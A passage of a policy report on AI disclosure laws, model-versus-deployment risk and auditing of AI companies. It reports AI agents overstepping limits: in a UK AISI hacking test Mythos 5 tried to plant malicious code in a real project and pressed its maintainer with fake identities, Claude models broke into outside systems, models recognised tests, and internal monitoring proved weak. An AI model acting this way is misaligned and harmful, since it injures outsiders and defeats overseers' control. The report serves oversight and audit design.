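Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which companies make such judgments, so that each company has to explain its decisions at the same points. This would make companies easier to compare. But all three of her examples concern decisions made before or at release, and she found them in public sources. Companies make decisions about bans and police referrals every day after release, so the list would help with conduct only if it covered monitoring in as much detail as testing.

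### Where SB 53 reaches conduct

SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the report on a new model, they must state its release date, intended uses and general restrictions, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

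The law regulates conduct mainly by requiring these large developers to follow their own frameworks. Suppose Alder is large enough for SB 53 to apply and promises in its framework that a specialist will review any suspected weapons request within a day. If it leaves such requests unread for a week, California's attorney general can sue it even if no harm results. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages that risk and, for large developers, compliance with the framework. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

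*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's approach. The state lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices and gives government bodies a role in checking their claims. The report concludes that the state still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

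SB 53 also protects employees who handle serious safety risks if they tell the authorities about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Their reports may be the most practical way for the state to learn that a company isn't following its framework. But legislators removed contractors from the protections before passing the law. If people at outside companies review ChatGPT conversations, as the plaintiffs in one proposed class action allege, SB 53 doesn't protect them in this way.

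### Where SB 53 stops

SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Fraud against pensioners is far outside this definition. A shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge is also outside it, because 35 people were killed or wounded, which is below the threshold, and a person carried out the attack. If OpenAI faced the same decision about a police referral again, SB 53 would not require it to tell anyone what it decided.

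Some events that sound like AI incidents may not have to be reported either. A developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, so this rule wouldn't cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face if nobody was physically hurt. The attack might still be reportable if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and had shown a materially greater catastrophic risk.

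Developers can also update a model without publishing a new report. A report is required when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" model, but the developer describes in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial. OpenAI treated the sycophantic version of GPT-4o as a routine update, and a developer could probably classify a similar change the same way today.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, so it would do little to reveal conduct under a Pentagon agreement that required secrecy.

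Late amendments narrowed the law. A California State Assembly analysis lists several, including limiting certain incident categories to cases of actual harm, adding the good-faith exception, and lowering the maximum penalty. According to another analysis prepared for the California Legislature, the maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with revenue above $500 million, that is less than 0.2% of annual revenue per violation.

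The same analysis shows that the amendments removed from public view the assessments of risks from a company's internal use of its models. Developers now send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential. There is good reason for this, since the documents could describe unfixed weaknesses. Starting in 2027, the state will publish an annual report on incidents, but it will combine the information and remove companies' names.

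### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. The act has the same definition of catastrophic risk and ban on false statements as SB 53, so it covers conduct similarly.

New York will require developers to report incidents faster, within 72 hours of determining or having good reason to believe that one occurred. It will also set higher penalties for repeat violations, up to $3 million each. Before large developers can operate a frontier model in the state, they will have to file a statement naming their main owners and contacts, but this will reveal little about how they behave.

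The most important difference may be the new office in the Department of Financial Services. It can write further rules, and developers will pay its costs, so it might avoid the shortage of money and staff that weakened the policing of food labels. But its incident reports will be exempt from New York's public records law, and the act doesn't let private citizens sue over violations.

### Crisis referrals from companion chatbots

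SB 243 deals with more ordinary dangers and covers conduct more fully. According to the California State Senate's summary, the law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law has several exemptions, so a court may have to decide how it applies to some general assistants.

Operators have to publish their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. From July 1, 2027, they must also send the state an annual report. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report must include how many times the operator referred users to crisis services in the previous year and a description of its procedures. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, so a simple keyword search probably won't be enough.

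The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the reports are not allowed to contain users' personal information. The state can therefore publish information about a very private subject without exposing anyone, which weakens the claim that privacy prevents all disclosure of conduct.

An earlier version of the California bill would have produced a much better record. It would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot brought up suicide first. A July 2025 California State Assembly analysis shows that the bill also called for independent audits with published summaries. The reporting section that became law replaced the two counts with the number of referrals.

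The number of referrals is hard to interpret without the counts that legislators dropped. Suppose two chatbots have the same number of suicidal users, but the first detects 1,000 of them and the second detects 500. If each refers everyone it detects, the second will report half as many referrals, and a parent could easily conclude that it was safer. The missing counts might still come out in court, because SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue, and their lawyers could ask the operator for its records.

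## Whether risk depends more on the model or on its deployment

Most disclosure duties in frontier AI laws concern the model. That makes sense if most of the danger comes from what models can do, but much less if it comes from how companies sell and supervise them. Researchers disagree about which matters more, and the events of 2026 support each side on different kinds of risk.

### The case that safety is not a property of a model

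In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody can judge whether an answer is safe without knowing its context. They added that a person who wants to misuse a model can leave that context out.

Suppose someone asks a model for a polite email telling employees to confirm their payroll details by Friday. A personnel manager might send that email, and so might a thief, who would add a link to a phishing website afterwards. The model receives the same request from both, so its developer can't train it to refuse the thief without also refusing the manager. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defenses against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in the filters that email services already run. They compared trying to make a model nobody can misuse to trying to make "a computer that can't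 be used for bad things". Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quoted that line when it publicized their essay (BKC, 2024).

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that safety engineers in older industries assess a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that setting includes the road layout and the speed limit, so the same software can be safe on a motorway and dangerous in a village. The paper calls this "downstream" safety. Researchers on frontier AI mostly study "upstream" safety, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, regardless of the application. By the engineers' standard, a system card is only part of a safety assessment.

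People who think risk depends more on deployment can accept that some models are more dangerous than others. They need only show that the same model can be safe in one setting and unsafe in another. Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5 show this, because the model handled long conversations about suicide far better on claude.ai than without a system prompt.

### The case that the model sets the limits

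A company's conduct can increase or reduce only the harm that its model is able to do. Mythos 5, for instance, succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.8 at building attacks on Firefox. Even if Anthropic had sold Opus 4.8 to any criminal who asked, without monitoring its use, those criminals wouldn't have gained Mythos 5's skill at building them.

The model matters even more once its weights have been released or stolen. The developer can no longer monitor users, so the only protection it can still provide is whatever it trained into the weights or kept out of them. A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out by removing it from the training data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this on open models that work with proteins and found it effective, but the protection might not last if someone trains the model further.

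Dangerous knowledge also differs from fraud in how long the offender needs the service. Alder's swindler needs it for a month, so closing his accounts in the second week protects the pensioners he hasn't yet written to. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only one good answer, which he will still have if he is banned the next day.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about missing context is weaker when the model does something harmful on its own, because the user may have no bad intentions and nothing to hide.

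*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, rightly argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor's title is broader than their best argument, which is about misuse and is strongest where harmful and harmless requests look alike. A request for a payroll email looks innocent, but a detailed request for help making a pathogen spread more easily gives a model much more reason to refuse.

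### A formula for expected harm

A simple formula shows how the two sides fit together:

expected harm = uses × share of uses that are harmful attempts × chance the system helps × chance nobody stops it × damage per success

Suppose people use a model 100 million times a year and one use in 100,000 is an attempt to do harm. That makes 1,000 attempts a year. If the system helps with a tenth of them, and monitoring stops half of those before they do damage, 50 succeed. At one unit of damage each, the expected harm is 50 units a year.

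Now the company adds a second channel of the same size, through a reseller that monitors nothing. Another 1,000 attempts produce another 100 successes, and the total rises to 150, although the weights and the model card have not changed.

| Situation | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| One monitored channel | 50 |
| A second, unmonitored channel of the same size | 150 |
| Both channels monitored | 100 |
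| One of two channels monitored, with a model that helps half the time | 750 |
| Both channels monitored, with a model that helps half the time | 500 |
| Any number of channels, with a model that cannot help | 0 |

Monitoring the second channel prevents 50 units of harm with the weaker model and 250 with the stronger one. If the model can't help at all, the company's conduct hardly matters. Conduct matters more with stronger models because it can prevent more harm.

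Risk depends on both the model and how the company deploys it. A system card is most informative about the chance that the system helps someone cause harm, but that chance depends on filters and routing as well as the weights. The company also influences the number of uses through its distribution deals, and the chance of stopping an attempt through its monitoring.

The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer. For example, it doesn't subtract the harm people would have done without the model. If the swindler could have used an open model instead, selling him a closed one adds little harm.

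It also treats the terms as independent averages, although skilled offenders probably get more help and are harder to catch. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 attempts come from amateurs, whom the system helps 5% of the time and monitoring stops 55% of the time. The other 100 come from experts, whom the system helps 55% of the time and monitoring stops 5% of the time. The averages are still 10% and 50%, but the expected harm is about 72 instead of 50, and the experts cause most of it.

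Because the formula uses a single figure for damage, it also gives the same result for a thousand small frauds as for one catastrophic attack that does as much damage as all of them combined, though few people would want regulators to treat the two alike. It leaves out the harm done by false alarms and the good the model does. It counts only harm that a person attempts, so it doesn't cover honest mistakes, flattery or an agent that breaks rules without being asked to.

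### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, the social network X added a button that let users edit pictures on the site with Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, which had the same owner. Many people used it to replace women's clothes in photographs with bikinis or underwear, and some did the same with photographs of children. Grok posted the results publicly, often under the original picture.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The New York Times used a narrower definition and estimated that Grok had made at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, out of 4.4 million images in total. In the nine days before that, Grok had made about 312,000 images in total.

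Around January 9, X began letting only paying subscribers request images from Grok's account, and the number of pictures fell sharply. The following week, X announced that nobody, including subscribers, could use the account to put real people in revealing clothes. Journalists could still get such pictures from Grok's separate app.

A reader of xAI's cards would have had little warning. The company's November 2025 card for Grok 4.1 dealt mainly with text, including refusals, deception, and knowledge that could help build a weapon. xAI's usage policy was more relevant because it already banned pornographic depictions of real people. But xAI had earned no points in the Transparency Index for usage data or impact, so outsiders had no regular figures in which to spot a sudden rise.

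The output grew about fourteenfold in little more than a week, then fell when X began charging for access. New weights probably didn't cause changes that fast. The model did have to be capable of convincing edits and not refuse these ones, and stricter refusals would have prevented most of the harm. But other companies also sold models that could edit photographs convincingly, and they had no comparable surge of public images.

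X's design probably also increased the share of harmful attempts, which the formula treats as given. X put a button beside strangers' photographs and displayed other people's results, so users needed no skill and little planning. Some of them would probably never have looked for a separate program to do the same thing.

### The UK cyber test

Grok was carrying out users' requests. During a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, models attacked people nobody had asked them to attack.

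AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise on a simulated network, run 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

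The settings contributed a lot to this. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. It hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, so it discovered activity that began on July 25 only on July 28, when general security software detected unusual traffic. The team then stopped everything within about an hour.

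All seven models took part in the exercise, but they behaved very differently. Mythos 5 took unauthorized action in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 combined. Faulty prompts don't fully explain the results, since a model sometimes broke the rules even when it had the instructions it needed.

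In an October study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers then compared eight models under more controlled conditions. They put the models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a clearly stated target, and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than that target.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
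|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

With the same scenarios, the rates range from zero to 60%, which is strong evidence that the model matters but weaker evidence that newer models are safer. The possibility that the scenario was a test of the model's behavior came up much more often with Anthropic's later models, although Mythos 5 raised it in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behavior and how much from recognizing the test. Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated.

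A model can also have a low attack rate because of practical obstacles. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, their reasoning was mostly about practical barriers, such as being unable to open an account. Opus 5 and several others mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more skilled model with the same tendencies might get past the barriers.

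The models' behavior also depended on the situation they were put in. In a second experiment, the researchers gave several models a summary of Mythos 5's work in the real incident, from just before it submitted the malicious code, and had them continue in a simulation. GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost never attacked in the 100 exercises, but both often continued this attack. A model that is given a half-finished plan may behave much worse than one that starts afresh, and companies routinely have models continue from such summaries in long tasks.

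The researchers added up to 16 statements to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, but Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, this helped a great deal but wasn't reliable, as Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

When researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it said that an attack in some versions of the scenario would harm a real person, yet it often attacked in those same versions. Most of the other models had the same inconsistency to some degree. A developer that tests its model mainly by asking questions could publish excellent results and miss this behavior.

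All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises, and the follow-up experiments were simulations. Still, the evidence fairly clearly supports AISI's (2026) conclusion that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Human caution prevented harm in July, but AISI admits that the margin was narrow in several cases.

### Blaming the misconfiguration

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The filters that Anthropic ships with its released models were off.

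In a letter to Congress, Anthropic called incidents of this kind "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than a sign of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the letter among complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed the letter could have been handled better.

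The letter's argument was partly right. The models could not have reached the outside systems without the configuration error, and Anthropic notes that its usual filters would have added a layer of defense. But a misconfigured connection only gives a model the opportunity to do so. A company has little reason to study the model if it blames only the setting, and it may fail to secure the next connection if it blames only the model.

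### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic assesses the chance of catastrophe from its models in a periodic risk report. The August 2026 edition covers models as of July 15, and the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed part of it in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication.

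Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

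This supports the view that the model limits the risk, at least for catastrophes. If a model can't carry out a long, hidden plan, companies with good and poor monitoring will have the same record. A year without disaster would then be weak evidence that either company's conduct was adequate.

The argument from limited ability also stops holding as models improve. METR had relied partly on it in a 2025 review, when it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it no longer had tasks hard enough to find the model's upper limit. By November, METR thought that Anthropic's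 July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although it still considered the catastrophic risk low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

In Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons, risk depended more on deployment than on the model. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company raised its past risk rating for help with known weapons of this kind, though to no higher than "low", after disclosing that it had missed an eleven-month gap in a classifier. The rating changed because the classifier had failed, although the models' knowledge was the same.

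### Models that companies use themselves

A company can deploy a model internally without selling it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a list of what developers should report about such deployments. It covers models that do privileged work inside a company, such as conducting AI research, producing training data, testing other models and maintaining core systems. It includes models that are also on sale, since a model may have access inside the company that no customer would give it.

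A company that uses its own model internally is still deploying it, even though there are no resellers, advertisements or injured customers who might sue. The company decides what the model can reach, how long it works unsupervised and who reads the logs. A misaligned model with this kind of access could plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of its successors. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on experimental OpenAI models that no customer could yet have misused.

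Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misaligned models are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use than through Anthropic's own use. In mid-July, only Anthropic's staff could use its most capable model, which the report calls "Model 2" and which was slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5. The system cards for Anthropic's products that month did not cover it.

Charnock and colleagues sort their proposed disclosures into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They would give priority to four questions:

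- What worrying behavior does the company watch for, and what will it do if it finds some?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safety measures apply to them?
- What share of changes to the systems that train frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is the most useful because the answer is a number that can change over time. If Alder's experts reviewed 90% of such changes in January and 20% in June, the company would depend much more on its models behaving well in June than in January, whatever their test scores.

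System cards are a poor place for these answers because companies publish them when they release a model, while internal work continues between releases. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. The confidential summaries that SB 53 requires already cover part of this work.

Publishing more could reveal to competitors that a company has started a large training run or is shifting computing power to internal research, and they might hurry to do the same. Detailed descriptions of monitoring could help a thief or a misaligned model avoid it. A company that must report its faults might also look for fewer of them. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. This would deal with most of the security problem, but companies might still avoid looking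 for faults they would have to report.

They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to check these reports, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. This seems optimistic for internal use. A customer can notice that a product doesn't match its description, but only the company's staff are likely to notice that an expert skipped a review. Companies will sometimes let outsiders examine internal use, as they did for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

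Voluntary rules may also leave out internal use. Mowshowitz reports that Calvin also complained that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value when models change every few months, but it leaves outsiders with no fixed promise to check the company against.

### The answer for each type of risk

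How much of the risk comes from the model and how much from its deployment depends on whether the model can do the harm at all, whether an offender needs to use it once or for weeks, and whether the company still controls the copy in use.

| Type of risk | What matters more | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and spam | Deployment | Single requests look harmless, and offenders need the service for a long time |
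| Sexualized pictures of real people | Deployment | Several companies' models can make them, so refusals and ease of access largely determine how many people do |
| Flattery and bad advice | Both | Training produces the fault, and the company's testing and response determine how long users live with it |
| Help with biological weapons | The model first, then filters and access | One good answer may be enough, so a later ban is too late |
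| Misuse of open or stolen weights | The model | The developer can no longer filter, monitor or ban |
| Agents that exceed their instructions | Both | Models differ greatly in how often they do it, and settings limit what they can reach |
| Catastrophe from internal use | The model, so far | Limited ability has probably done more than safeguards to keep the risk low |

For fraud, the conduct of the whole market matters more than that of any one company. If one company bans a swindler and he moves to a competitor, the first company's record improves, but the pensioners he targets are no safer. Fewer models are likely to be of real help with biological weapons, so one careful developer can make more difference there, at least until somebody releases an equally capable model with open weights.

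Access controls can also become less effective when other models improve. AISI has tested whether coding agents can rebuild specialized biological AI tools from published papers. If they can do this well, a laboratory that carefully vets everyone who asks for such a tool will protect less than it expects, even though neither its tool nor its vetting has changed.

The entries in the table can therefore change from one model to the next. If a model is bad at a dangerous task, a lax company and a strict one cause similar amounts of harm. The harm depends much more on who can use the model and who monitors its use when the model is good at the task. Anthropic applied this reasoning to hacking in 2026, when it sold Opus 4.8 widely but reserved Mythos 5 for vetted partners.

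## How audits could examine deployment conduct

In a model evaluation, testers give a model tasks and record what it does. An auditor of deployment conduct would instead use contracts, computer records and statements from staff to check the company's claims about how it sells, monitors and advertises the model.

Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why tests of a finished model can't replace audits of how a company deploys its models. Many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, such as whether monitoring covers every deployment and how staff respond to worrying behavior. Tests just before release also come too late to catch some dangers, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which arose earlier in development. Apollo's examples hold up, though it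 has an interest in the argument because it wants to do these audits inside companies itself.

### The evidence an auditor needs

Suppose Alder, the invented company with six investigators, makes the claims in the table and hires an auditor to check them.

| Evidence | Alder's claim | What the auditor needs | How Alder could withhold or stage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Every reseller must report fraud to Alder within a day | All signed contracts and amendments, and a list of the resellers Alder bills | Hand over the standard contract but not the exceptions |
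| Logs | Alder screens every conversation and keeps it for 30 days | Raw logs for dates the auditor picks, and billing records for the same dates | Send some customers' traffic through a server that keeps no logs |
| Change records | Alder tests every change to its filter before release | The full history from the release software, with test results | Write approvals afterwards, or label large changes as minor |
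| Enforcement files | Reviewers decide flagged cases correctly within a day | A complete list of flags, with messages, notes, times and appeals | Leave embarrassing cases off the list, or clear the backlog just before the audit |
| Marketing approvals | Staff have evidence for each claim before it runs | Advertisements, drafts, researchers' comments and dated test results | Run the test after the advertisement, or approve claims only by phone |
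| Staff accounts | Managers follow reviewers' advice on police referrals | Private interviews with people the auditor picks, including former staff and contractors | Choose or coach the people she meets |

Many of these tricks are easier to catch with a second set of records that the company keeps for another purpose. If Alder billed customers for 10 million conversations in a week but the filter's log contains only 8 million, either 2 million went unscreened or the log is incomplete. The billing records are a useful check because the finance department had no reason to think about the filter when it sent the bills.

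Interviews can settle questions that documents leave open. The families suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge allege that investigators wanted to call the police and that managers overruled them. OpenAI disputes who took part in the decision. An auditor who read the reviewers' notes from June 2025 and interviewed each reviewer alone for an hour could probably have established most of the facts without a lawsuit.

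Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit. That is a benefit of auditing, but it makes the weeks after an announcement a poor guide to the rest of the year. The auditor should therefore pick her files from the months before Alder knew she was coming.

### What 299 clean files can show

Alder's filter raises about 10,000 flags a week, so the auditor can't reread every file. Suppose she draws 299 of last quarter's files at random and finds no wrong decisions. If 1% of the decisions were wrong, each file would have a 99% chance of being right, and the chance that all 299 were right would be 0.99^299, or just under 5%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

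With 298 files the chance would be just over 5%, which is why she needs 299. That number hardly changes with the size of the company, so 299 files would be enough for Alder or for OpenAI. To reach the same conclusion while allowing for one error, she needs 473 files. At half an hour per file, 299 files would take her about 150 hours.

A low overall error rate can still hide a high rate in one group of cases. If reviewers get 15% of the French-language cases wrong and these make up 5% of the files, those errors add only 0.75 percentage points to the overall rate. The sample would contain about 15 French files, and there is roughly a 9% chance that none of them would contain an error. An auditor who wants the same assurance about French cases has to draw another 299 files from those cases alone.

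The calculation also assumes that Alder has given her a complete list. If 200 of 10,000 files contain errors, a random sample of 299 has about a 1 in 400 chance of missing all of them. If someone at Alder removes 150 of the bad files first, that chance rises to more than one in five. She should therefore compare the number of files with the number of flags in the filter's own log before she samples.

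### Looking for cases the filter missed

Swindlers the filter never detected have no enforcement files, so even a perfect set of files can't show how many swindlers Alder missed.

Suppose the filter is much worse than Alder believes and misses as many dangerous conversations as it catches. It would then miss about 100 in 10 million conversations each week, or one in 100,000. The auditor would need to read about 300,000 random conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that the filter missed. At five minutes each, reading them would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

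If she found exactly one, the true rate could still plausibly lie anywhere from one in 12 million to one in 54,000. Software could read the conversations for her, but it would have to work differently from Alder's filter or it might miss the same ones.

An auditor will do better by looking where missed cases are likely to be. Most filters give each conversation a score and flag those above a threshold. Suppose a filter missed 100 dangerous conversations, and 50 of them are among the 20,000 that scored just below the threshold. One in 400 of those 20,000 is dangerous, so the auditor would need to read only about 1,200 to expect to find three, which would take 100 hours. If she found three, she could estimate that the 20,000 contained about 50.

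She would learn nothing from this about the nearly 10 million conversations with lower scores. A clever swindler's letters might score close to zero, so she should also start from complaints by victims, questions from the police, and accounts that share a payment card with a banned one. Samples chosen in these ways are good for finding failures, but she still needs a random sample to estimate the error rate for all of Alder's traffic.

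She could also plant test cases. Suppose she opens 60 accounts and follows scripts in which a user slowly reveals a plan to hurt someone. If Alder catches 45, its detection rate for such scripts is about 75%, give or take 11 points. Her scripts may be easier or harder to detect than real cases, but she knows the right answer for each one. Somebody at Alder would have to know about the test, so that the company doesn't report a fictional user to the police.

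An evaluator has already done something similar with a company's internal safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.

### The transcripts Anthropic's first search missed

In July 2026 Anthropic searched its records for hacking tests in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic said in September that software had examined about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. But the search missed a set of transcripts from other tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident.

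Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

Random sampling would have been nearly useless. If each incident filled a single transcript, an auditor would have had to read about 254 million of the 481 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one incident. Preparing records for an outsider was more useful because it exposed a gap in the list. The wider search is reassuring, though Anthropic used Claude to look for misconduct by Claude. An outside auditor would want to add some known incidents to the transcripts and check whether the search found them.

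### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) contains the most detailed plan for auditing AI companies. It proposes that outside experts with secure access to private information verify developers' claims about safety and security, and compare the companies' conduct with relevant standards. The auditors would examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors," in which someone tests one part, such as a model, and draws a conclusion about everything around it.

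They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What she could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, selected documents, key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | Samples of training and testing logs, decision records, past incidents, staff from across the company | Problems in areas she didn't sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
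| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, internal messages about safety, any decision she asks about | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice, by several teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-4 infeasible today, and they call their cost estimates very uncertain.

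AAL-1 is too weak for auditing deployment conduct. An auditor at that level would read Alder's procedure for handling flags, interview the manager in charge and largely take his word for it. At AAL-2 she could pull the 299 files and compare the procedure with what reviewers did. She would also check that the model she examined was the one customers were using. But she would still assume that Alder wasn't actively deceiving her, so she would need something closer to AAL-3 to catch someone who deletes files.

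The largest developers can afford audits. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company that brings in $500 million, the level at which California's SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. If Alder replaced its filter in May, nobody should rely on an April report about the old one. This approach suits deployment better than the yearly certificate common in other industries, because a company can change a filter or a system prompt at any time.

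The paper's plan covers misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social harms such as addiction. Fraud and police referrals fit, but an exaggerated claim about tax help fits less well, so a consumer regulator might have to audit the marketing. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to carry out the audits it recommends.

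### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's successive reviews of Anthropic show what outside evaluators gain from more access. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

The October review of the August report was lighter, and by Brundage's standards it was less than an AAL-1 audit, because Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal report but ran no tests. Anthropic made no redactions, and they say that its feedback led to only minor changes. Even so, the examples missing from the public version lowered their opinion of Anthropic's monitoring, so a reader of that version would have thought better of the company than a reader of the full report.

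On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasizes that Anthropic gave up its veto. The company can still require narrow redactions. It compared the team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks.

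The first results came three weeks later. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

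Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see, much as shareholders trust an accountant who has seen the books. But accountants work under common standards, and a regulator can punish them for bad work. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it matters more that other experts can't examine it.

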